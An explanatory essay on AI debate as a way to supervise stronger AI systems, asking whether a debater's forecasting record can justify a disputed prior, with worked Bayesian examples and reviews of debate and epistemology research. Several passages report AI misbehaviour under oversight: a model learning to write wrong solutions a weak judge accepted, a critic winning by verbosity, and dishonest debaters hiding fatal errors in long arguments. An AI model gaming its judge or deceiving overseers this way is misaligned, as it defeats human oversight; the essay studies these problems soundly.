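# Can an AI debater's forecasting record justify its priors?

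## AI debate, disputed priors and calibration

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI debaters argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Some disputes depend on a prior, the probability that a person or system gives a claim before considering the evidence under discussion. Often neither debater can prove its prior step by step, so a debater may instead cite how well its past forecasts matched events. Whether this should influence the judge depends partly on what the judge can check in a debate.

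### How a weak judge might reach the right answer

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two debaters see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each debater for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

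Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees that no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument, not everything that could be said for and against the two places. That line can stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments because two opponents chose it, each looking for the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate a single move can still count the score when two strong players have finished.

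In a debate about how many primes lie below some enormous number, the judge may have to test only one number. Alice states the total and how many of those primes lie below the halfway point. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the two halves must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They offered the result only as an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

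A single debate transcript is weak evidence that the winner's answer is correct. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser was raising the criticisms that mattered. Debate is mainly a way of training models, and the hope is that training them extensively to win produces debaters that give correct answers.

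Experiments support the idea with reservations. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single adviser who argued for one answer brought no gain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, but accuracy held up as training went on. Kenton and colleagues had to cap the length of the critiques because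 the critic in early runs learned to win by being verbose.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a narrower condition for debate to help. The study tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to treat its statements as testimony and summarize them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are few. All three teams also used questions with known answers, which a dispute about the future does not have.

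### Knowing by steps and knowing from examples

In both the holiday and prime number examples, the dispute breaks down into steps, and the judge can check the last one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested how well this works on harder questions by having people debate physics problems before lay judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could then say only that some step was probably wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

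*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which one debater, Alice, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and the other, Bob, either attacks one of them or objects that the argument as a whole is too fragile. Suppose Alice's claim holds if most published papers on a subject support it, and she says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has miscounted at least a quarter of her supporting papers, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she counts only 50 papers out of 99, a single miscounted paper would overturn the result, and Bob wins by pointing this out. The debaters repeat the procedure until they reach a sub-claim that a human judges directly.

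The theory does not cover how the judge evaluates that last sub-claim. Li and colleagues, like the theorists before them, model human judgment as a black box that returns an answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* likewise lists good human input as a requirement separate from debate's own rules. If the last sub-claim is a prior on which the judge has no sound opinion, a well-designed protocol presents the dispute clearly but does not resolve it.

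Barnes and Christiano identified the source of this difficulty in 2020. Their working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step about what follows from what, as in logic or computation. The other is to generalize from data, by matching patterns or updating probabilities. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning. But they observed that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they could, in reasonable time, write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. An expert's trust in a concept may rest on experience rather than on a chain of simpler principles.

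They added that an honest debater may know something for a reason it cannot convey to the judge, such as an intuition based on seeing many examples. The remark concerned only whether the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. In the discussion under the post, Barnes wrote more generally that debate probably works poorly for supervising knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data.

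She explained why in the interview with Filan. Suppose a model relies on a rule of thumb because the rule worked throughout its training. In principle, the model could report how well the rule did on each half of the training data, and its opponent could challenge either figure. In practice, an efficient learner keeps the rule but not the cases, so neither debater can count how often the rule worked.

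Barnes described a possible remedy, worked out with Christiano, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. If every husky in a set of labeled photographs happens to stand on snow, the rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf" and the rule "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit the photographs equally well, but people find the first far more plausible in advance. The proposal is to search for instructions that people find plausible and that fit the data, then have people apply them to new cases. Barnes called it more a research proposal than an algorithm. It also relies on people having a sensible prior, as they do about dogs, but they may not have one about a technology that nobody has used before.

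### A dispute over a prior

In an invented example, a judge must decide whether a new kind of safety-critical software is more likely than not to fail in its first year. Debater A starts from 2%, the share of routine upgrades that failed in their first year, while Debater B starts from 20%, the share of first-of-a-kind systems that did. Each figure is a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a class of similar cases. The class a debater picks is the reference class.

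A trial run then turns up a fault. Both debaters agree that such a fault is five times likelier in software that will fail within the year than in software that will not. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is five. A's prior of 2% is odds of 2 to 98. Multiplying by five gives odds of 10 to 98, a probability of 10/108, or about 9%. B's prior of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, which become 100 to 80, a probability of 100/180, or about 56%. The debaters agree about the fault and the arithmetic, but their different priors lead A to answer no to the judge and B to answer yes.

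More evidence would help A and B agree on whether failure is likely, though slowly. B's odds of failure stay about twelve times A's however much evidence they both accept. Failure becomes more likely than not at any likelihood ratio above 4 starting from B's prior, and above 49 starting from A's. Two independent faults of the same kind give a ratio of 25, which is enough for B but not for A, who would need a third. A forum essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, argues that evidence helps even less with disasters that have never happened. Another quiet year fits theories that predict disaster about as well as theories that do not, so the likelihood ratio stays near one and the prior barely changes. The example here is a milder case because engineers can test software.

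The judge of a debate also has a prior. Carro and colleagues instructed AI models to hold either a true or a false general belief about a topic before judging debates on it. When its belief was true, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 91% of the time before the debate and 93% after it. When its belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with a false belief, but only from 3.5% to 20%. Being instructed to hold these beliefs may have made the models less likely to change their answers.

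Part of the dispute between A and B can be checked. A can present the record of routine upgrades, B can present the record of first-of-a-kind systems, and each can look for miscounts in the other's list. But even if both base rates are correct, the software belongs to both classes, since it replaces an older program and nobody has built anything quite like it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem: a single event falls into many classes with different frequencies, and the frequencies do not show which class to use. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the problem also arise for accounts that do not define probability as frequency.

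NASA faced a dispute of this kind over the risk of losing a space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman examined it in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his 1986 appendix to the official report on the loss of Challenger. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or roughly 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets, and said special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials did not dispute the count, but objected that it covered unmanned rockets, which they considered the wrong reference class for a manned vehicle, whose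 probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

A forecaster can also combine reference classes. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt with instructions to think of several reference classes, estimate a probability for each, and combine them, giving more weight to the more informative ones. Equal weights on A's and B's figures give a prior of 11%, which the fault in the trial run raises to 38%. The judge would have to put more than four-fifths of the weight on B's class to find failure more likely than not. The dispute is then about weights instead of classes, and again a debater may have learned its sense of the right weights from many examples and be unable to explain it.

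### Calibration and track records

B may also be able to offer its forecasting track record. A track record, or record for short, consists of a forecaster's probabilities on resolved questions (forecasting questions whose answers people now know), along with the actual outcomes. The forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies, so that events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time.

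The Brier score measures a forecasting record by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25. Here is an invented record for B on 100 resolved questions.

| Probability B gave | Questions | Events that happened | Average squared gap |
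|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 0.16 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 0.21 |
| All questions | 100 | 26 | 0.142 |

In the 20% row, the eight events that happened each have a squared error of 0.8 squared, or 0.64, and the 32 that did not each have a squared error of 0.2 squared, or 0.04, so the average is 0.16. B is perfectly calibrated in this table, although a forecaster who said 26% every time would be too. B's Brier score is still well above zero because B was seldom close to certain.

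The software's first year is a poor substitute for such a record. The result comes too late for the judge, and it takes many questions to identify the better forecaster. If we ignore the trial-run fault and assume that B's 20% is exactly right, the software has an 80% chance of getting through the year without failing. If it does, A's 2% earns the better (lower) score, 0.0004 against B's 0.04.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small across many simultaneous predictions, even though they cannot solve it for an individual case. B's record covers a hundred questions, but the judge is deciding about one piece of software, so on this argument the judge still faces the problem.

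Still, the judge can inspect a record. B cannot explain the intuition behind its 20% and may no longer have the examples that produced it, but a hundred forecasts and their outcomes fit on a few pages. That record is evidence about B and contains no reason for putting this software in one class or the other. When A demands a reason for the 20%, B might answer that its probabilities have been right before. Nobody appears to have published a paper on whether such evidence should move a judge in a dispute over a prior, so any answer has to draw on research on debate and forecasting, and on epistemology and economics.

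## The case for accepting a track record in support of a prior

People often have to choose between experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. The case for letting B's record count starts from how they might do this sensibly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion on the subject that they would trust. A judge who hears 2% from A and 20% from B and cannot tell which class of software matters is in nearly the same position.

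### What a novice can check

Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. Arguments are of limited help because the novice cannot verify much of what an expert says and has trouble judging how strongly it supports the conclusion. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman thought this a reasonable sign of greater expertise, but he warned that skilled debaters can look better informed than they are. AI debaters rewarded in training for winning have this skill.

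A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru believes adds nothing, however reliable the guru is. The same test would apply if the judge asked several more AI models about the software.

Goldman thinks that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". He argues that a novice can check an expert's past answers without knowing the subject, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, the novice can infer that this person has some special information or method, without knowing what it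 is.

In some of Goldman's examples, luck is an unlikely explanation for success. A doctor picks one medicine out of thousands, and the engineers of the first Moon landings had to find a workable series of steps among countless others. Yes-or-no forecasts are individually weaker evidence because a guesser will get many right, so B needs a long record.

The expert has reasons for the conclusion, while the novice has reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. B offers the judge the second kind of reason when it cites its record. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 critique of the literature that Goldman began, agrees that he and his successors had very good reasons to assess the experts instead of the issue itself.

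Goldman cautioned that novices only occasionally learn experts' track records. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the records of two expert witnesses. An AI debater is easier to assess than a person in this respect, because a developer can put thousands of questions to a model and store the answers, and every copy of the model has whatever skill produced them. But Goldman wrote about verifying expertise within a domain, and B's past questions may not belong to the same domain as the software.

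### When a probability is justified

Reliabilism, a school of philosophy, supports B more directly. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot give reasons for it. Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* (2018) gives the example of Aafira and Halim, who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira is confident because she has noticed that about nine in ten days like today were followed by sunshine, and Halim is confident just because he likes the sun. Only Aafira's confidence seems justified, because of how she arrived at it.

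A probability of 90% is neither true nor false, so reliabilists needed another standard of success. In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief* (2014), Dunn proposed calibration, which he took from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. His test counts both what a process has done and what it would do in similar circumstances. Dunn did not claim that passing this test is enough to justify a probability.

Tang (2016), in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, showed why a calibrated record may not justify a forecaster's probabilities. In a city where it rains on one day in five, a forecaster who announces a 20% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but ignores the weather data. Tang therefore counts a probability as justified if it matches how often such claims are true given the evidence it is based on, and if no fuller body of evidence that the forecaster has would give a different figure.

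One of Tang's examples closely resembles the judge's situation. Jack makes a series of statements on a subject his listener knows nothing about, but the listener knows that Jack deliberately says something true 60% of the time and something false the other 40%. The listener seems justified in giving each statement a probability of 60%, despite having heard no argument for any of them.

Pettigrew argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, once suitably repaired, count the same probabilities as justified, but that neither explains why anyone should want such probabilities. Calibration alone is too easy to achieve, since a person who gives 50% to every claim and 50% to its negation is perfectly calibrated whatever happens. Pettigrew starts instead from accuracy, which is closeness to the truth as measured by a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the Brier score for example, forecasters expect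 to score best by stating the probability they believe. A probability is then justified if no other would have a noticeably better expected score given the same evidence. This standard counts the same probabilities as justified as the other two accounts do.

Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, extends these three general accounts to priors. One tradition in probability theory allows any internally consistent prior, including certainty that the Moon is made of green cheese. Beddor instead proposes that a prior is justified only if it is accurate enough, on average, across relevantly similar situations. Suppose there are two such situations, one rainy and one sunny, and the score is one minus the squared gap between the prior for rain and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for sun), so that higher is better. A prior of 90% scores 0.99 in the first and 0.19 in the second, an average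 of 0.59. A prior of 20% averages 0.66. The best prior is 50%, which averages 0.75. In general, the most reliable prior for a claim equals the share of similar situations in which the claim is true.

A and B could now argue about which situations are similar to the launch of this software, which is the reference class problem again. Tang has a partial answer, adapted from the philosopher William Alston. In Tang's example, Ida is 90% confident that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. Darwin was born only once, so Tang looks at other claims that the same mental mechanism would make Ida 90% confident in, such as other things her teacher says about Darwin. Her confidence may be justified if about 90% of those claims are true.

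This is the most useful thing reliabilism offers B. If one mechanism produced both the 20% for the software and the 20% forecasts in B's record, the relevant class is B's other 20% forecasts. The invented record contains 40 of these, and eight of the events happened. The judge would not have to decide whether the software counts as a routine upgrade or a first-of-a-kind system. But the argument requires a single, definite mechanism behind each probability, and Tang acknowledges that Alston assumed this without fully defending it. It also requires that B used the same mechanism for the software as for the earlier questions.

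B's 20% is a prior only relative to the fault in the trial run. B's training has already shaped it, whereas Beddor's priors are those an agent has before any evidence. For probabilities that an agent reaches by learning, Beddor asks whether the process of revising them is reliable. A forecasting record bears on that question more directly, because B's learning produced every forecast in it.

Under reliabilism, B's 20% is justified if B's process is reliable, whether or not anybody knows it. But the judge needs a reason to believe that the process is reliable, and as Goldman observed, a listener cannot appeal to a justification that exists only in the speaker's head. B uses its track record to give the judge that reason.

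### How far the record should move the judge

Full trust in B would mean following what philosophers call a deference principle:

P(event | B says p) = p

The judge adopts a probability of p for an event after learning that B gives it that probability. Tang's listener does much the same with Jack, adopting a probability based entirely on what is known about the speaker. The judge's rule has the same form as the Principal Principle, which Beddor summarizes as matching one's probability to one's estimate of the objective chance, except that B's probability takes the place of the chance.

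The principle requires more than good calibration. Calibration is an average over many questions, so B's 20% forecasts could come true 20% of the time overall even if they were too high on software and too low on elections. The judge must believe that B does not tend to be too high or too low on questions like this one, that B is reporting its real estimate, and that B has taken account of everything relevant that the judge knows. Tang's rain forecaster illustrates the last condition. Someone with no other information can reasonably adopt the daily 20%, but someone who sees a storm approaching should not.

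A judge will seldom be sure of all this and can defer in part. Suppose the judge's own figure for the software is 2%, and the judge thinks it 50% likely that B is reliable on this question, meaning that its probability deserves full deference. Suppose also that a record as good as B's is four times likelier if B is reliable than if it is not. The odds that B is reliable go from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The judge then weights the two figures accordingly:

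0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

The fault in the trial run multiplies the odds of failure by five, as before. The table gives the results for different degrees of trust in B.

| Judge's probability that B is reliable | Blended prior | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |
| 80% | 16.4% | 49.5% |
| 100% | 20% | 56% |

The record has greatly raised the judge's probability, but only to 49.5%, just short of the "more likely than not" needed to change the verdict. A record about 4.4 times as likely under reliability as under unreliability would change it. When the probability is this close to the threshold, the verdict depends on the judge's rough guess about the strength of the record.

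That guess is hard to make. One way to get a ratio of four is to compare two explanations of B's forty 20% forecasts. Exactly eight successes are about four times likelier if such events happen 20% of the time than if they happen 32% of the time. But if a forecaster's 20% events happen 32% of the time, the judge should read its 20% as 32%, not ignore it. The simple blend allows only for forecasters who deserve full deference or none, and most real forecasters are somewhere in between.

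The blend also ignores what B's answer reveals about B's reliability. If the judge puts the probability of failure at 2% even assuming B is reliable, then the judge must expect a reliable B's figure for this question to average 2%. A reliable B therefore had at most a 10% chance of saying 20% or more, since a higher chance would push the average above 2%. Suppose the chance was exactly 10%, and that an unreliable debater, needing a high number to win, would say 20% or more one time in five. B's answer then halves the odds that B is reliable, from 4:1 to 2:1. The blended prior drops to 14% and the probability after the fault to about 45%, so a debater needs a better record to support a more surprising prior.

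A may also have a track record, and the judge would then need to weigh both records instead of falling back on 2% whenever B proves unreliable. If B had already heard about the fault when it said 20%, multiplying by five would count the fault twice. The judge should therefore ask for the probability B gave before hearing about the fault, ideally one recorded at the time.

### What the judge would gain

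Deference is attractive mainly because it lets the judge use knowledge that does not fit into an argument, such as the confidence from experience that Barnes and Christiano described. If B has learned from thousands of software launches but can no longer list them, a judge who accepts only arguments must ignore what B learned, whereas a track record lets the judge use that knowledge without reconstructing it.

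A judge who stays at 2% when the true chance of failure is 20% can expect a Brier score 0.032 worse than the best available, and a judge who adopts 20% when the true chance is 2% loses the same amount. For a judge who is 80% confident that B is right, the expected loss is 0.026 from ignoring B, 0.0065 from copying B outright and 0.0052 from the blend. By the judge's own estimate of B's reliability, the expected loss from ignoring B is therefore five times the loss from partly deferring to B.

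The loss would persist even if the judge were as good a forecaster as any person alive. Nothing limits an AI system's calibration to the human level, and a judge who refused to defer would give up any advantage the system had beyond that level. The blogger Scott Alexander judged on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that the best AI and human forecasters had become too close to tell apart. He expected AI to pull clearly ahead within about a year if the trend continued.

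Alexander proposed making forecasting the "opinion layer" of AI. Companies train their chatbots to avoid taking sides on controversial questions, which he considered mostly good but also a waste, because better thinking could matter most on those questions. He suggested certifying a method of answering instead of the answers. An AI system could use the method that predicts best on a forecasting benchmark to form its own views on contested matters. If asked how to vote, the system would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and leave the user to decide which was better. If asked about a marriage, it might give an 85% chance of divorce within five years.

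This is close to the reliabilist position, since the certificate covers the process and each opinion is credible because of the process that produced it. Part of an argument about bias would also be about the quality of a score, which people with different politics could check, instead of the content of an opinion. Alexander expected some systems to remain biased even so. He suggested prediction markets as a further test, in which people should trust the AI system that wins money from the others.

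Alexander's own behavior shows how hard the proposal would be to follow, because a judge can avoid deferring to a forecaster by calling any unwelcome question unusual. He asked two AI forecasting services for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander's political allies had put much of their money and energy into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope. He decided that the question was probably unlike the ones the services had proved themselves on, and noted that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters, people chosen for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. He may well have been right, but he admitted that it was a "bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

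Alexander was once more optimistic about how far good judgment extends. In *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, he suggested, only partly joking, finding economists who believed in an early settlement of the Americas when that idea was fringe, and then taking their investment advice. If there is a general ability to pick out the truth among competing claims, success on one hard question is some evidence of success on another.

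### A protocol built on calibrated advisers

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) tested an alternative to debate that relies more on the advisers' probabilities than on the judge's ability to follow their arguments. Two AI advisers begin with different answers to a question. In each round, both read the other's last argument and identify the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. They then revise their confidence, keep their answer or adopt the other's, and write a new argument. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds. The judge, a weaker model, then reads the exchange and answers the question.

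The protocol comes with a theorem that it beats debate when the judge is weak and the advisers are "reasonably calibrated". Suppose an adviser picks whichever answer it considers more likely. Each time it is wrong, its stated probability was at least 0.5 away from the truth, so the squared gap was at least 0.25. Its error rate therefore cannot exceed four times its average squared gap. With two advisers, the chance that either is wrong is at most eight times the larger of the two averages, and when both are right the judge almost always accepts their shared answer. A very weak judge of a debate is right about half the time, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the larger average is below 0.0625.

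That average is a Brier score, which makes the condition much stricter than calibration. In the invented record, B is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.142, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that score. Advisers can meet the condition only if they are nearly certain and nearly always right, which is seldom possible in a dispute about a prior.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers started with the right answer. The judges averaged 62.1% with the new protocol and 49.2% with debate, no better than tossing a coin between the two advisers. The new protocol did better in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. Judges who read independent arguments from both advisers scored 57.0%.

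But one adviser in each pair was stronger, and always siding with that adviser would have scored 64.6%. A judge who knew the advisers' records on such questions could have skipped the discussion and done slightly better. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on samples in which each adviser was initially right about half the time, so that this shortcut would score only about 50%. Across the 12 combinations, the new protocol averaged about 59% and debate about 42%. The new protocol's discussion does seem to add something beyond identifying the better adviser.

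It is less clear that calibration was responsible. The advisers reported high, medium or low confidence, which Jiang and colleagues converted to 75%, 50% and 25%. On that scale the smallest possible squared gap is 0.0625, so no adviser could have met the theorem's condition. An adviser that always reported high confidence would average 0.0625 when right and 0.5625 when wrong. GLM-4.6, one of the four advisers, averaged about 0.07 when right and 0.54 when wrong, so its confidence hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet the pair that included GLM-4.6 gained 21.3 percentage points over debate, compared with 4.3 for the other pair.

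Across both pairs, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, accepted the advisers' shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, including those in which the advisers had agreed on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and acknowledge that both their protocol and debate are vulnerable to dishonest advisers.

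## The case that a record counts only on questions of the same kind

Alexander had no rule for deciding that the treaty question was too unusual for a good forecasting record to cover. Thomas Larsen, who forecasts AI development, has proposed a strict rule. In an online discussion, Larsen argued that superforecasters' views on AI risks should hardly change anyone's mind, because a track record justifies deferring to a forecaster only in "the literal domain" where they built it. Larsen observed that people with good views on their own subject often have crazy views on others.

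### Other reasons to defer

Larsen would also defer to some people without seeing a forecasting record. A mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics deserves belief even from someone who cannot follow the proof, because mathematicians can check results and their profession selects heavily for people who get them right. Philosophers and sociologists deserve less of this trust because their claims are harder to verify. Larsen would also trust the conclusions of someone who regularly changed people's minds with clear, sound arguments, even if one of the arguments was too hard to follow. A listener should probably also defer to a person or AI system that is honest and much smarter than the listener, although many of the smartest people a few hundred years ago were superstitious.

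None of this helps B much. Training selected B for winning debates, which at best selects for good priors only indirectly. B argued soundly about the fault in the trial run, but so did A, since they agreed about it. B may be far smarter than the judge, but A may be just as smart, and the judge cannot assume that a debater rewarded for winning is honest. The remaining support for B's priors is its forecasting record, and by Larsen's rule a hundred good forecasts about elections would count for almost nothing in a dispute about software.

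Larsen objected that superforecasters had shown their skill mainly on geopolitics and had then badly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The superforecasters Larsen had talked to mostly argued from the low base rate of extinction from new technologies, but Larsen thought AI was more like a new, smarter species than like an ordinary technology. A and B also disagree about which reference class should supply the base rate, and someone who is good at forecasting elections may not be good at choosing that class.

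Larsen's rule is hard to apply to questions that span several fields. One reply in the discussion pointed out that forecasts about AI may depend on regulation, technical progress and how quickly the technology spreads, and that nobody has a verified record in all three. Ballantyne (2019), who introduced the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts passing judgment outside their own field, calls such questions hybridized. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*, a summary of Ballantyne's argument, gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable energy. An infrastructure engineer knows more than a layperson about how to do this, but would still be trespassing without some knowledge of climate science. Experts from the different fields could answer the question together.

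The judge could try something similar by asking for separate records on programming faults, operators' mistakes and the conditions in which the software will run. But somebody would still have to combine the answers into one probability, and there may be no record of anyone doing that.

According to the same reply, part of Larsen's argument was circular, because Larsen used a personal view of how to reason about AI to dismiss forecasters who rejected that view. Larsen admitted doing so but did not think it was circular, since listeners have to assess for themselves whether an argument is correct. A judge with no sound view about the prior cannot make that assessment, which is why B offered a record.

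### The generality problem

B's best argument from reliabilism was that one mechanism produced all its 20% forecasts, so the judge could check how often those came true without classifying the software. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, deny that a belief comes from just one kind of process. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes there is a maple nearby. The chain of events in Smith's eyes and brain happens only once. Reliability is a tendency, so only a type of process that can happen again can have it. Smith's chain of events is an instance of endlessly many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable, and recognizing maples by their typical look is more so. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, but Smith is doing that too, because the window is a solid obstruction.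 Reliabilists must say which type counts before they can call Smith's belief justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for an answer. It must follow a general rule instead of picking a type case by case, it must give defensible verdicts, and it must not covertly rely on a judgment about whether the belief rests on good evidence. Without a rule, they argue, crediting "the relevant type" of process is like explaining a horse's win by saying it was the suitable type of horse. The same objection applies to a debater who tells the judge to look at "similar" past questions without a rule for what counts as similar.

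Alston, whose idea Tang adapted, held that only one type of process is psychologically real for each belief. Conee and Feldman reply that many are real at once. Someone who boils a pot of water at sea level is boiling water at sea-level pressure, boiling water, and boiling a liquid, and all three descriptions are physically accurate. Likewise, the process that produced B's 20% is accurately described as forecasting failures in new software, as forecasting software failures, and as forecasting yes-or-no events.

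Making the type as narrow as possible does not help. A type that includes only processes with exactly the same causes will normally lead to only one belief. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who has decided for no reason that the magic number for elms is nine. Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have that pattern of notches, the narrowest type is perfectly reliable, and Jones's numerology rates as highly as a botanist's knowledge. Larsen's "literal domain", taken to the same extreme, would contain only the question in dispute, on which B has no record.

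Conee and Feldman concluded that reliabilism looks hopeless. Bishop argues in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* that other plausible theories of justification face the same problem. The problem arises whenever people defend a belief by pointing to the reliability of the process behind it. A judge who rejects B's record and relies on their own judgment because it has worked well before must also say which past judgments count.

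### The reference class dispute, one level up

Suppose B's hypothetical record grows tenfold and now contains 400 forecasts of 20%. These forecasts cover delays, cancellations and cost overruns as well as failures, and the judge sorts them by subject.

| Class of past question | Forecasts of 20% | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All software | 100 | 20 | 20% |
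| Software of an established kind | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| First-of-a-kind software | 50 | 3 | 6% |

B is perfectly calibrated over all subjects and over all software, but only because its errors on the two kinds of software cancel out. This reverses the two sides' positions in the original dispute over how to classify the software. A called it a routine upgrade to defend a 2% prior, but now has to call it first-of-a-kind to discredit B's record. B wanted the first-of-a-kind class for its base rate and would now prefer any other. B might also object that forecasts about delays should not count against a forecast about failure, which would divide the questions again.

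If A wins this second dispute, the judge might cut the probability that B is reliable on this question from 80% to 20%. The blended prior falls from 16.4% to:

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

After the fault, the probability of failure is 23% instead of 49.5%, and A wins comfortably. A judge who corrected B's 20% to the 6% in the table would get 24%, but the two results are close only by coincidence. If 20 of the 50 events had happened instead of three, B's forecasts would have been too low, and the correction would raise the prior to 40% and the final probability to 77%. Returning to 2% because B was badly calibrated would then be a serious mistake.

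Where B has no record at all, there is nothing to correct, and the blend puts most of its weight on the judge's own 2%, for which the judge may have no relevant record either. The reply to Larsen argued that in subjects where nobody can verify much, the lack of evidence weakens every view, including one's own. People often conclude that their own opinion deserves more weight when there is no clear expert, an idea the reply described as probably true at the margin but greatly overrated. The choice of fallback matters a good deal here. If the judge put the remaining 80% of the weight on 11%, halfway between the two base rates, the blended prior would be 12.8% and the probability after the fault would be 42%.

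### Whether the second dispute is easier to settle

The judge now seems to face a regress. To choose a row of the table, the judge must decide which differences between questions matter, and a debater can challenge that decision too. The regress does little harm, though, if the choice of class matters less at each step.

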